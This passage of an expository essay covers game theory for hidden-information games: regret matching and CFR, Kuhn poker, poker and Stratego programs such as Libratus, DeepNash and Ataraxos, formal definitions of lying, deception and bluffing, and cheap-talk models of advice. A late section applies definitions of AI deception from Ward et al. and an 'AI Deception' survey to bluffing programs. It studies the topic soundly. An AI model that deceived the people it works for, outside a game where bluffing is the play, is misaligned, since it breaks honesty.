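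Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that rules of this kind often guarantee a total regret of at most k√T after T rounds, for some constant k. The gap is then at most a constant multiple of 1/√T, so it must shrink to zero as T grows, but halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many rounds.

### From one decision to a whole game

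The number of complete strategies in a game grows exponentially with the number of situations a player might face. A player with six decisions and two options at each has 64 strategies, and one with 50 such decisions has more than 10¹⁵. No program could keep a separate regret for each strategy.

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, keeps regrets for single decisions instead. It treats as one decision all the positions that a player cannot tell apart, because they differ only in what is hidden from him. Such a group is called an information set. At each information set I, the program applies regret matching to the values

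v(I, a) = sum over positions h in I of [probability that the deal and the opponent's choices lead to h] × [his expected payoff if he takes a at h and then follows his current strategy].

The first bracket leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the position, which is why the values are called counterfactual. A player who always opens with a bet can therefore still learn how to respond if he checks and his opponent bets. In the example, 2s − 1 is a counterfactual value that weights each card the bettor might hold by how often he would be dealt it and bet.

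Perolat and colleagues explain that minimising regret at every information set has been proved to minimise the regret of a player's whole strategy. So the average strategies again approach equilibrium. The average at each information set must give more weight to the rounds in which the player's own earlier choices made him likely to reach it.

### Kuhn poker

The usual first test for such a program is a game that Kuhn published in 1950, played with a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each ante 1 chip and receive one card. The first may check or bet 1 chip. If he bets, the second may call or fold. If he checks, she may also check, and the higher card wins, or she may bet 1 chip. He must then call or fold. Each player has six information sets, one for each card in each of two situations, with two possible actions in each set, so the program stores only 24 regrets.

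The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. She always bets or calls with the king. With the queen she checks if she can and calls a bet one time in three. With the jack she never calls, but after a check she bluffs one time in three. The first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies, one for every number α between 0 and 1/3:

- With the jack, he bets with probability α and folds if he checks and she bets.
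- With the queen, he always checks, then calls a bet with probability α + 1/3.
- With the king, he bets with probability 3α and calls if he checks and she bets.

The bet is half the pot, so by the usual formulas one bet in four should be a bluff and the opponent should call two thirds of the time. The first player bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, so when the opponent has the queen, one bet in four is a bluff. When the first player has the jack, the opponent is equally likely to have the queen or the king. The opponent always calls with the king and calls one time in three with the queen, so he calls a bluff two thirds of the time overall.

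If α is zero, the first player never opens with a bet. His average results in the six possible deals are then as follows.

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | +1 |

These add up to −1/3, and dividing by six gives −1/18 chip per hand, the value of the game to the first player. Every other α gives the same value, so the first player can do equally well without ever bluffing, but the second player needs to bluff.

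Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026) use Kuhn poker to check their version of CFR in *BluffJAX*, a collection of hidden-information games for testing programs. They measure a strategy's exploitability, which is how much an optimal opponent would gain against it. Choosing every action at random has an exploitability of 0.4583 chips per hand, compared with zero for an equilibrium.

### Poker at full scale

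Real poker has the same structure but far more information sets. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, a program that plays two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Cepheus used a faster variant called CFR+ and came so close to equilibrium that its creators called the game essentially solved. According to Perolat and colleagues, the largest games to which researchers have applied such methods, using compressed tables of regrets, have about 10¹⁴ information sets.

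No-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips, is a much larger game. Libratus, built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at the two-player version in 2017. According to Reddi and colleagues, it used Monte Carlo CFR, which updates regrets for only a random sample of the game in each round.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints Brown's recollections of the match. At the end of each day, his team gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held, including those it had folded. Brown estimates that a player in an ordinary game sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals still lost. The logs helped them so little because, as in Pick-a-Hand, an equilibrium strategy is safe even against someone who knows it.

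The professionals were also unprepared for the size of some of Libratus's bets. Brown recalls that people usually bet $25 to $100 into a $100 pot, whereas Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might spend five minutes deciding whether to call. Such a hand beats only bluffs, so its holder is in the same position as the caller in the game with one hidden card. By that game's formulas, the opponent should call a $10,000 bet into a $200 pot only 2% of the time, and 49.5% of such bets should be bluffs, which makes calling almost an even gamble for $10,000.

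Good players had avoided overbets because they associated them with bad players, who go all-in for no reason. Brown says that overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, and that professionals now train with poker programs. Pluribus, another program by Brown and Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. By 2026, hold'em had become a standard benchmark. Reddi and colleagues include it alongside games that machine-learning researchers had not studied before, such as the card game Bluff.

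### DeepNash and Ataraxos

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and then tries to capture the other's flag. Most pieces have a number, and when two of these meet, the higher number wins. A spy can capture the 10, but only by attacking it. Players can see where the enemy pieces are, but they learn what a piece is only when it fights. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em, so a program can't keep a table of regrets.

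DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues developed at DeepMind, replaces the table with a neural network, a large adjustable formula that turns a position into probabilities for each move. This makes averaging awkward, because the program would have to store or imitate every earlier version of the network. Perolat and colleagues therefore used a method whose latest strategy approaches equilibrium by itself. They change the payoffs so that a player who chooses action a loses

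η × log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

where π_ref is a reference strategy and η is a constant, here 0.2. The opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum. The program then shifts probability towards actions that do better than average until the strategies stop changing, adopts the result as the new reference strategy, and repeats the process.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate this with matching pennies. In both players' starting reference strategies, the player shows heads 99.9% of the time. At the end of the first stage, the player who wants the coins to match shows heads 89.6% of the time, and the other player does so 26.3% of the time. Applying the formula again gives about 47% and 39%, and a third stage gives 48% and 50%.

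Perolat and colleagues tested DeepNash for two weeks in April 2022 on Gravon, an online games platform. It won 42 of 50 ranked games and reached third place in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe several of its moves as bluffs, though only in the sense that a human observer might use the word. In one game, DeepNash chased an 8 with a scout, which is only a 2, as if the scout were the 10. The opponent lured the scout towards his spy, attacked with the spy and lost it. They call this a positive bluff because the piece seemed stronger than it was. In a negative bluff, DeepNash moved its real 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking it.

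DeepNash also gave up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one game it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but gave that move zero probability, presumably because the capture would have revealed the 9. In another it had lost a 7 and an 8, but its remaining pieces were all hidden, while five of its opponent's strongest had been revealed. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and won.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that the Gravon result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left the site by 2022, and the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to search for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it. Sokota and colleagues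 built a rival program, Ataraxos, so they have an interest in the comparison, but the 2023 results support their criticism.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for a weakness, knew that the program would not adapt to him, and was offered $100 for each win. This was a much harder test than DeepNash faced, though 20 games can't prove that Ataraxos has no weakness. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* dates the study's publication in *Nature* to 1 October 2026.

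Ataraxos also learned from self-play. Sokota and colleagues trained it with a penalty for straying too far from random play, which they gradually reduced. When they reduced it too quickly, the program's play lost its variety early and often became easy to exploit. A second network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos runs a search in which it uses these estimates to sample possible arrangements of the pieces, plays out its options against a copy of itself, and makes one more small adjustment to its move probabilities. When Sokota and colleagues removed the limit that keeps the adjusted strategy close to the trained one, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it reached without search. The search had exploited quirks of the copy that other opponents did not share.

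Players who faced Ataraxos found its pieces unusually hard to identify from their moves. It used some common bluffs less often than people do, and it also used bluffs that people consider too risky. In Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026), Gabriele Farina, one of its creators, says that a person may panic when an opponent exposes their most valuable piece, while the program doesn't overreact in a way that reveals its other hidden information.

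The training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and requires more bluffing. It beat three of the four top-ranked players and won its final match against Niemeijer by 31 games to 14, with 5 draws.

Even simpler training, which rewards a program only for winning, can work. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program this way to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. So a program can outplay the best people at such a game without a method designed to find an equilibrium, although a winning record alone doesn't show how close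 its strategy is to an equilibrium.

### More players, or payoffs that are not zero-sum

The guarantee for average strategies depends on the players' gains and losses adding up to zero. In other games, self-play can still produce strong programs, but playing an equilibrium strategy no longer ensures a good result.

Suppose Alice and Bob drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each must keep to the left or the right. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If Alice follows the first and Bob the second, they crash. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players can follow different equilibria without harm, because each player's strategy secures the value of the game whatever the other does.

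Averaging can fail too. If both drivers keep left in odd rounds and right in even ones, they never crash, and neither regrets switching sides. But each driver's average strategy is to choose each side half the time, and if they do that independently, they crash in half of the rounds.

Poker with three players is still zero-sum, but no two players' gains and losses have to cancel out. In one known family of equilibria for a version of Kuhn poker with three players and four cards, the second player always loses an average of 1/48 chip per hand. By changing one of his probabilities, he can shift chips between the other two players without changing his own result or leaving equilibrium. Even if the first player plays her part perfectly, her losses depend on that choice. Similarly, no theorem guarantees that Pluribus's strategy will at least break even against five others, so the evidence of its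 strength is its record against professionals.

Sokota and colleagues applied their method to *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" play as a team against a "landlord". The resulting program beat the best earlier programs, but in these tests the same program controlled both peasants. Each peasant therefore had a partner with the same learned habits, which a player can't count on when teamed with a stranger.

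The way a program learns can also determine which equilibrium it reaches. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Dharna and colleagues describe experiments in which two programs played this game repeatedly. When each learned independently, they kept defecting. When each considered how its actions would affect what the other learned, they arrived at tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and defects only in response to a defection. If the game is likely enough to continue after each round, both patterns are equilibria, but the programs that cooperate earn more.

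## What counts as a lie, a deception and a bluff, and whether anyone is fooled in equilibrium

In the game with one hidden card, the caller knows that a third of the bets she faces are bluffs. A program that learned the game by regret matching also bluffs, though it keeps no record of what its opponent believes. Whether the bettor or the program deceives anyone depends on the definition of deception. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) gives definitions precise enough to check against the numbers in a game.

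### Sobel's definitions

In Sobel's model, a sender learns a hidden fact, the state θ, and sends a message m, which can be a sentence or an observable action such as a bet. The receiver sees m and then chooses an action y. Let μ(θ | m) be the probability she gives to θ after seeing m. Her payoff depends on the state and on what the players do, but not directly on the message.

Some messages have an accepted meaning, which is that the true state belongs to a certain set. The message is true if the state is in that set, and a lie if the sender knows it is not. It is the whole truth if the set contains only the true state. A player with a queen who says "I have a queen or a king" tells the truth but not the whole truth. A message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie.

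This definition doesn't depend on the sender's aims, so an ironic remark is a lie even if everybody recognizes the irony. Many philosophers would disagree, because they think a lie requires an intention to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it was false, and whether the speaker wanted to deceive. Each of these features made people more likely to call the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most.

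Deception depends on what the receiver comes to believe. A message m is deceptive in state θ if the sender could have sent another message n such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ,

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a belief that gives the true state no probability at all, and n gives it some. In other words, m leaves the receiver with the beliefs that n would have given her, diluted with beliefs that exclude the truth.

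If there are only two possible states, the definition requires only that n would have led the receiver to assign the true one a higher probability. With three or more, it is stricter. Suppose that A is true, and that the receiver assigns A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10% after m, but would have assigned them 50%, 10% and 40% after n. Compared with n, m lowers the probability of the true state, but it also lowers the probability of the false state C, so it does not meet the definition.

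Whether a message is deceptive depends on what the receiver would have believed after a different message, regardless of what she believed beforehand. Silence can therefore be deceptive if the sender could have told her more. But he can't deceive her if she would believe the same thing whatever he sent.

A message is damaging if another message would have led the receiver to do something that pays her more in the true state:

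U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)).

Deception is not always damaging. A doctor who hides the details of a terminal illness deceives the patient, perhaps for the patient's own good. Sobel proves that when the sender and receiver have identical payoffs, no message sent in equilibrium is damaging.

Finally, a bluff is a deceptive act that the sender would not choose if the receiver knew the state. Sobel calls any act the sender would not choose in that case a charade, whether or not it deceives. In a standard model of the job market, able workers take a degree only to prove their ability, and employers correctly work out who is able. The degree is a charade because the workers wouldn't take it if employers already knew their ability, but it gives nobody a false impression. A player who acts weak with a strong hand can also be bluffing in Sobel's sense, although poker players usually call this slow-playing.

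A lie need not deceive. If referees exaggerate in recommendation letters and employers discount the praise by the right amount, the letters contain lies but the employers have accurate beliefs. A true message can also deceive. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, takes an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy road or a bad one. His pursuer, Kongming, waits beside the bad road and lights campfires there, which reveal his true position. Cao Cao assumes the fires are a trick, takes the bad road and is caught. A poker bluff is deceptive but isn't a lie, because a bet has no accepted meaning.

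### Right about the odds, wrong about the card

In equilibrium, a caller who faces a bet thinks there is one chance in three that it is a bluff, and over many hands she is right. So the bettor does not seem to have deceived her.

By one definition, a bluffer in equilibrium deceives no one. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, define deception as causing false beliefs through communication and exploiting them. They call a belief false if it doesn't fit the sender's actual strategy, and players in equilibrium have no such beliefs. Kartik et al. say that a poker bluffer exploits a belief that is imprecise but not incorrect.

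Kartik and colleagues allow for deception by adding credulous receivers, who take messages literally. Suppose that a financial analyst overstates every forecast by four points. An experienced investor subtracts four and knows the truth, while a credulous one is deceived and pays too much. Kartik and colleagues use this to explain why a regulator might force banks to separate their research from their investment banking. The rule would protect credulous investors without affecting those who can already decode the forecasts.

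Sobel agrees that a rational receiver is not deceived "on average", but he judges deception by her beliefs in the particular case. When the bettor has a losing card, a bet leaves the caller further from the truth than a check would, even though she knows his strategy. Sobel concludes that deception is compatible with equilibrium, and that a player who mixes in a zero-sum game with a hidden fact is nearly always bluffing.

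The two sides agree on every probability, so their dispute is partly about a word, but it also reflects a real difference. A weather forecaster who gives a one-in-three chance of rain has made no mistake when it rains, as long as it rains on a third of such days. The caller is in much the same position, but the bettor, unlike the weather, chose to bet with this losing card and could have shown her the truth by checking. That choice matters under Sobel's definition but not under the one Kartik and colleagues use.

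Sobel's definition is very broad, though. It implies that a seller deceives his customers if he truthfully discloses part of what he knows when he could have disclosed all of it, even if they know more than they did before. Sobel considered using the receiver's earlier beliefs as the baseline instead, so that this seller would not count as deceptive. He rejected this because a sender could then count as deceptive even when the receiver ignores him.

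### Does a bluff harm the caller?

In the game with one hidden card, the bettor always bets with a winning card, so a check tells the caller that his card is a loser. After a bet, the chance that it is a loser is 1/3. In Sobel's formula, p is 1/3 and ρ is certainty that the card is a winner, so a bet with a losing card is deceptive. It is also a charade, because if the caller could see the card, she would call and he would lose 2 chips, whereas a check loses him nothing. A poker bluff is therefore also a bluff by Sobel's definition.

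It is less clear that the bluff harms the caller. The table shows the caller's belief and average payoff in equilibrium, with the antes again belonging to neither player.

| | He checks | He bets |
|---|---|---|
| Probability she gives to a losing card | 1 | 1/3 |
| Her payoff if the card is a loser | 2 | 2 |
| Her payoff if the card is a winner | 0 | −1 |

When he checks a losing card, she wins the pot of 2 chips. When he bluffs with it, she folds half the time and wins nothing, and calls half the time and wins 4, so she again averages 2. The two averages must match because he is indifferent between bluffing and checking, and whatever he doesn't win goes to her.

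His habit of bluffing still costs her half a chip per hand, because it makes her call some of his winning bets. But betting with a winning card is not deceptive, because checking would have convinced her that he had a losing card.

Sobel does not make this calculation, and it doesn't fit his model exactly. He assumes that the message does not affect the receiver's payoff directly, so it can harm her only through her response. In poker, a bet also raises the stakes, so a bet with a winning card costs her a chip even though it deceives nobody. We can separate the two effects by keeping the bet but letting her see the card. She would then always call a bluff and win 4 chips instead of an average of 2, so by that measure not knowing the card costs her 2 chips.

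An auditing game that Sobel takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász fits his model better. The state θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The sender knows the state and reports 0 or 1. A report of 1 earns him B, but he pays a penalty P if the state is 0 and the receiver audits him. She wants to choose a number y close to θ, and loses (y − θ)² plus the cost of any audit. Suppose B is 1, P is 2, and her audit cost, which only she knows, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4/9.

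In equilibrium, he reports honestly when the state is 1 and lies half the time when it is 0. A report of 1 is therefore true with probability 2/3. If she doesn't audit it, her best choice is y = 2/3, with an expected loss of 2/9. She therefore audits whenever an audit costs less than 2/9, which happens half the time. A lie earns him 1 − 2 × 1/2 = 0 on average, the same as the truth.

These are the frequencies of the betting game, but here the false report is a lie, is deceptive and damages the receiver. An honest report of 0 would have cost her nothing. After a lie she either pays for an audit or chooses 2/3 and loses 4/9. She still knows exactly how often he lies. (Sobel also calls the false report a bluff, which is right if the sender would have to pay the penalty even when she already knew the truth.)

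### Signals that everyone has learned to discount

Philosophers have had a similar argument about animals. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an imaginary numerical example. A male firefly enters an area that contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes him certain that he has found one. If a predator then begins to flash too, its flash lowers his estimate of the chance of a predator from 1/6 to zero, even though one is there.

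Now suppose that the prey adapt until they respond correctly to both kinds of flash. A flash then means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. When a predator flashes, it doubles the probability that the prey assign to the truth, which is that a predator is there, so it is no longer obvious that the flash deceives anyone.

Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept that it doesn't. They call a signal deceptive if it misleads the receiver and the sender benefits. It misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall than they were before. They argue against an earlier definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who thought a signal misleads if it raises the probability of some false state. In their example, a ball is under one of three cups. If you turn over the third cup and it is empty, the probability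 that the ball is under each of the others rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those two cups is also empty, so the probability of a false state has risen, but you are better informed than you were. The predator's flash likewise rules out an empty area and leaves the odds of mate to predator at two to one.

Sobel's definition leads to the same conclusion if the predator's only alternative is to stay dark, because the prey would then be convinced that the area was empty.

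Fallis and Lewis think that a receiver who knows the sender's strategy can still be deceived. They say that deception should be possible at the poker table even when the opponent expects it. By their test, the bluff with one hidden card is misleading, because the card is a loser and the bet lowers the probability of a loser from 1/2 to 1/3. The bettor bets all his winners and only half of his losers, so a bet changes the odds between them. By contrast, predators flash as reliably as mates do, so a flash leaves the odds unchanged.

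If the bettor had a winning card at least two times in three, he would bet every hand. His bets would then leave the caller's estimate of the odds unchanged, so they would no longer mislead by Fallis and Lewis's test. Sobel's definition gives no firm answer here, because it compares the bet with a check that never happens, and Bayes' rule does not determine what the caller would believe after a check.

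Whether a lie misleads someone can depend on how finely we describe the facts. One reader's comment on *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* imagines a population in which 2% of people are evil and lie about it. Everyone else tells the truth, and half of them are good and half are evil. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he falsely says yes. The probability that he is an evil liar rises from 2% to about 4%, but the probability that he is evil, which is presumably what you wanted to know, falls from 51% to about 4%. Another reader objects that in a properly strategic model all the evil people would lie, so you would learn nothing from the answer.

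Poker raises the same difficulty. In the nine-card version of von Neumann's game, the first player bets with a 1, an 8 or a 9. When he bluffs with the 1, his opponent's probability that he holds a 1 rises from 1/9 to 1/3, whereas a check would have reduced it to zero. If the state is defined as the exact card he holds, the best bluff in the game is, oddly, not deceptive by either Sobel's definition or Fallis and Lewis's.

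But to decide whether to call, a player with a 5 mainly needs to know whether her card is better, not exactly which card he holds. The probability that hers is better is 4/9 before he acts. His bet lowers it to 1/3, whereas a check would have raised it to 1/2. So by both definitions, the bluff deceives her about whether her card is better. She folds and gives up 2 chips that she would have won if he had checked. Averaged over every card she might hold, the bluff costs her 1/9 chip. It seems sensible to apply the definitions to whatever the receiver's decision depends on, though whether she is deceived then depends partly on what she wants to know.

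In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis later gave up the conclusion that mimicry misleads nobody and proposed a new account of what a signal means, under which the prey is misled. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes another way to reach that result, suggested by Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett. They define a signal's meaning by the cases in which the sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates want to find each other, so the flash means that a mate is here, and a predator's flash is false even if the prey fully account for the chance that it comes from a predator. A poker bluff can't be false under this definition, because two players in a zero-sum game never want the same thing.

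Definitions based on who gains from a signal also have problems. Martínez argues in *Deception as Cooperation* that Skyrms's definition counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

### Does deception need an intention?

Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. *Deception as mimicry* notes that accounts modelled on human deception don't carry over easily to other organisms. They are also hard to apply to programs that bluff.

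Fallis and Lewis define deception by whether a misleading signal benefits the sender, not by whether the sender intends to mislead. Natural selection or learning will make beneficial signals more common, so it is no accident that the receiver is misled. Regret matching works this way, since it makes bluffs more frequent when they would have earned more. By this standard, a program that bluffs only because it minimised regret is deceptive.

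Sobel writes that deception requires the sender to have a "theory of mind", meaning a model of how the receiver interprets his behaviour. The program has no such model. Its regrets depend on how often its opponent calls, but not on what she thinks, so it cannot deceive if Sobel's requirement is taken literally.

His formula, however, uses only the receiver's beliefs after each message, and these beliefs are the same whether a person or a program makes the bet. The requirement matters most when the sender is mistaken about the receiver. Sobel would then use the beliefs that the sender expects to cause, so someone can try to deceive and fail. A program that has no expectations about the receiver's beliefs can't fail in this way.

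In 2023, Ward and co-authors proposed a definition of deception for AI agents that still requires intention but defines it through behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) restates the idea. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would be content with the other policy if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

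In the example given there, one player is usually strong and occasionally weak, and can defend or retreat. The other attacks only if the first retreats, so the first always defends. If no attack were coming either way, the first player would be willing to retreat when weak, so he defends to prevent an attack.

The regret-matching program passes a similar test early in its training. While the caller folds too often, bluffing earns more than checking. If she were certain to give up the pot whether the program bet or checked, checking would earn just as much and the program would have no reason to bluff. So it bluffs in order to make her fold. The test is harder to apply once both players reach equilibrium, because bluffing and checking then earn the same. The nine-card game doesn't have this problem, because bluffing with a 1 earns strictly more than checking.

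Making someone fold doesn't necessarily give her a false belief. The definitions in Ward et al. refer only to behaviour, so we have to infer the caller's belief from what she does. When she folds, she acts as she would if she had seen that the card was a winner. This inference lets us apply the definition without knowing what either player thinks, but it attributes to the caller a belief she would deny holding. She thinks there is one chance in three that the card is a loser, and folds because a call would do no better on average.

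*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of known cases, uses a working definition that counts a system as deceptive if it systematically leads others to believe false things in order to promote some outcome other than seeking the truth. The system need not aim at false beliefs. The regret-matching program bluffs systematically to win chips, but it meets this definition only if the caller's belief is false, and she is right about the odds. Removing intention from the definition therefore does not settle the dispute between Sobel and Kartik and colleagues.

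Most programs stop learning before they play anyone, which complicates the question of intention. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* uses a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A regret-matching program does this during training, and in the worked example it stopped bluffing once the caller began to call every bet. A finished program with a fixed table of probabilities would keep bluffing against the same caller and losing chips. If it has any intention, we can find it only by treating the training that produced the table as part of the system.

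## When talk is cheap: what words can convey between players with different interests

A poker player can mislead a rational opponent by betting, but not by telling her that he has a good hand. His statement is cheap talk, a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, commits nobody to anything and can't be verified. When the players' interests are completely opposed, such messages make no difference in equilibrium. When their interests partly coincide, messages can convey some information, though usually less than the speaker has.

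### Why opponents ignore each other's words

In the game with one hidden card, suppose the bettor can say something after he bets. He wants his opponent to fold when he has a losing card and call when he has a winning one. If she believed him, he would claim a winner whenever he was bluffing and claim to be bluffing whenever he had a winner. Once she noticed, she would call when he claimed a winner and fold when he claimed to be bluffing, so he would do better to tell the truth. Then she would start to believe him again. As in matching pennies, each pattern gives one of them a reason to change, and the cycle stops only when she can learn nothing useful from what he says.

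Crawford gives the general proof in words. Suppose that in a zero-sum game the receiver could earn more by responding to the sender's messages than by ignoring them. Her gain would be his loss, and he could avoid it by saying the same thing every time, whatever he knew or planned. So he would not send informative messages in the first place. He can't gain from talking either, because she can always ignore him. The proof covers intentions as well as facts. If Bob announces in matching pennies that he will show heads, Alice should still show heads half of the time. (Strictly, the proof excludes only messages that would help the receiver. A poker player can safely tell his opponent what he had for lunch.)

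In his survey of signalling, Sobel defines a babbling equilibrium as one in which the sender's message doesn't depend on what he knows and the receiver's action doesn't depend on the message. Every cheap-talk game has one. If the receiver ignores the message, the sender does equally well whatever he says, so he may as well babble, and if he babbles, the receiver is right to ignore him.

Babbling, or sending messages unrelated to the truth, can occur even between players who want exactly the same thing. In an example from *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022), the sender knows whether the state is high or low, and both players earn 2 if the receiver's action matches it and nothing otherwise. If he tells her the state and she believes him, they earn 2 every time. If he babbles, she guesses right half the time and they average 1. Babbling is a coordination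 failure for these two players, whereas players with completely opposed interests can't do any better than babbling.

Talk can also fail to convey information between people who are not opponents. Every job applicant wants the highest wage, so if calling oneself able raised the wage, all applicants would do it and employers would learn nothing. Sobel points out that talk can be informative only if senders who know different things want different responses. The poker player meets this condition, since he wants a call with one card and a fold with the other, but his opponent always wants the opposite.

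### What a bet adds

We can think of a statement as a bet of zero chips. For a pot of P and a bet of B, the caller's equilibrium calling frequency was P/(P + B), which is 1 when B is zero. She can see his card without risking any chips, so she has no reason to give up the pot because of something he said. When he bets 2 chips, she has to risk 2 of her own to see the card, so she sometimes folds, and a bluff can succeed.

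The bet also puts his own money at risk, and the risk is greater with a weak hand. In equilibrium he gains by betting with a winning card but is indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing, so she can reasonably take a bet as evidence of a winning card. A statement puts no money at risk, whichever card he holds.

Economists call the general version of this the single-crossing condition. If a weak type of sender is just willing to send a costlier signal to get a better response, a strong type strictly prefers to send it. The job-market model meets this condition because able workers find a degree easier to obtain, so the degree works as proof of ability. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that words also become costly signals if lying is costly to the speaker.

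By Sobel's definitions, a lie in a cheap-talk game is never a bluff. If the receiver already knew the truth, every message would leave the sender equally well off, so he would have no reason to avoid the lie.

### An adviser who wants a little more

Most advisers share some, but not all, of the interests of the people they advise. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose an engineer knows the right amount, θ, for a town to spend on a bridge. The mayor doesn't know θ, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million. She listens to the engineer, then spends y. Her loss is (y − θ)², so she wants to spend exactly θ. The engineer's loss is (y − θ − b)², so he wants her to spend b more than θ.

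The engineer can't reveal θ exactly in equilibrium. If the mayor could work out θ from his report, then with b = 0.05 and θ = 0.40, he would send the report he normally sends when θ = 0.45. If she tried to correct for this by subtracting 0.05, he would add 0.10.

He can still tell her roughly how large θ is. If he has only a few broad categories to choose from, exaggerating means moving up a whole category, which may lead her to spend more than even he wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true one. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and repaired mistakes in the proof, and the theorem stands.

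An indifference condition determines the boundaries. Let r, s and t be three neighbouring boundaries, from lowest to highest. If the mayor learns that θ lies between r and s, she spends the midpoint, (r + s)/2, and if it lies between s and t, she spends (s + t)/2. An engineer whose figure is exactly s must be indifferent between the two reports, or engineers with figures close to s would switch from one to the other. He wants her to spend s + b, so this amount must lie halfway between the two:

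s + b = ½ × [(r + s)/2 + (s + t)/2].

Rearranging gives

t − s = (s − r) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b.

If b = 1/20, the engineer wants an extra 50,000, and each interval is 1/5 wider than the one before. With three intervals, the widths are w, w + 1/5 and w + 2/5. They must add up to 1, so w = 2/15, and the boundaries are 2/15 and 7/15.

| True figure | Mayor spends |
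|---|---|
| 0 to 2/15 | 1/15 |
| 2/15 to 7/15 | 3/10 |
| 7/15 to 1 | 11/15 |

At the first boundary, the engineer wants 2/15 + 1/20 = 11/60, which is halfway between 1/15 and 3/10. Four intervals won't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1. There is also an equilibrium with two intervals, divided at 2/5, and a babbling equilibrium in which the mayor always spends half a million.

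The engineer is most precise when the figure is low. He wants the mayor to think the bridge needs more money than it does, so she can trust him when he admits it needs very little. When he says it needs a lot, she learns only that θ is above 7/15.

Some of the engineer's reports harm the mayor even though they don't deceive her by Sobel's definition. Suppose θ is 0.14, just above the first boundary. The engineer sends the middle report, and the mayor spends 0.30. The low report would have led her to spend 0.067, which is closer to the right amount. But it would also have convinced her, falsely, that θ was below 2/15, so the middle report leaves her with the more accurate belief. For b = 1/20, reports harm her in this way one time in ten, when θ is less than 0.05 above either boundary.

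### How vagueness grows with the conflict of interest

With N intervals, the extra widths add up to 4b × (1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), or 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must be less than 1 to leave room for the narrowest interval. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several values of b.

| Engineer's bias b | Number of intervals | Width of the top interval | Mayor's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
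| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.0308 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.0608 |
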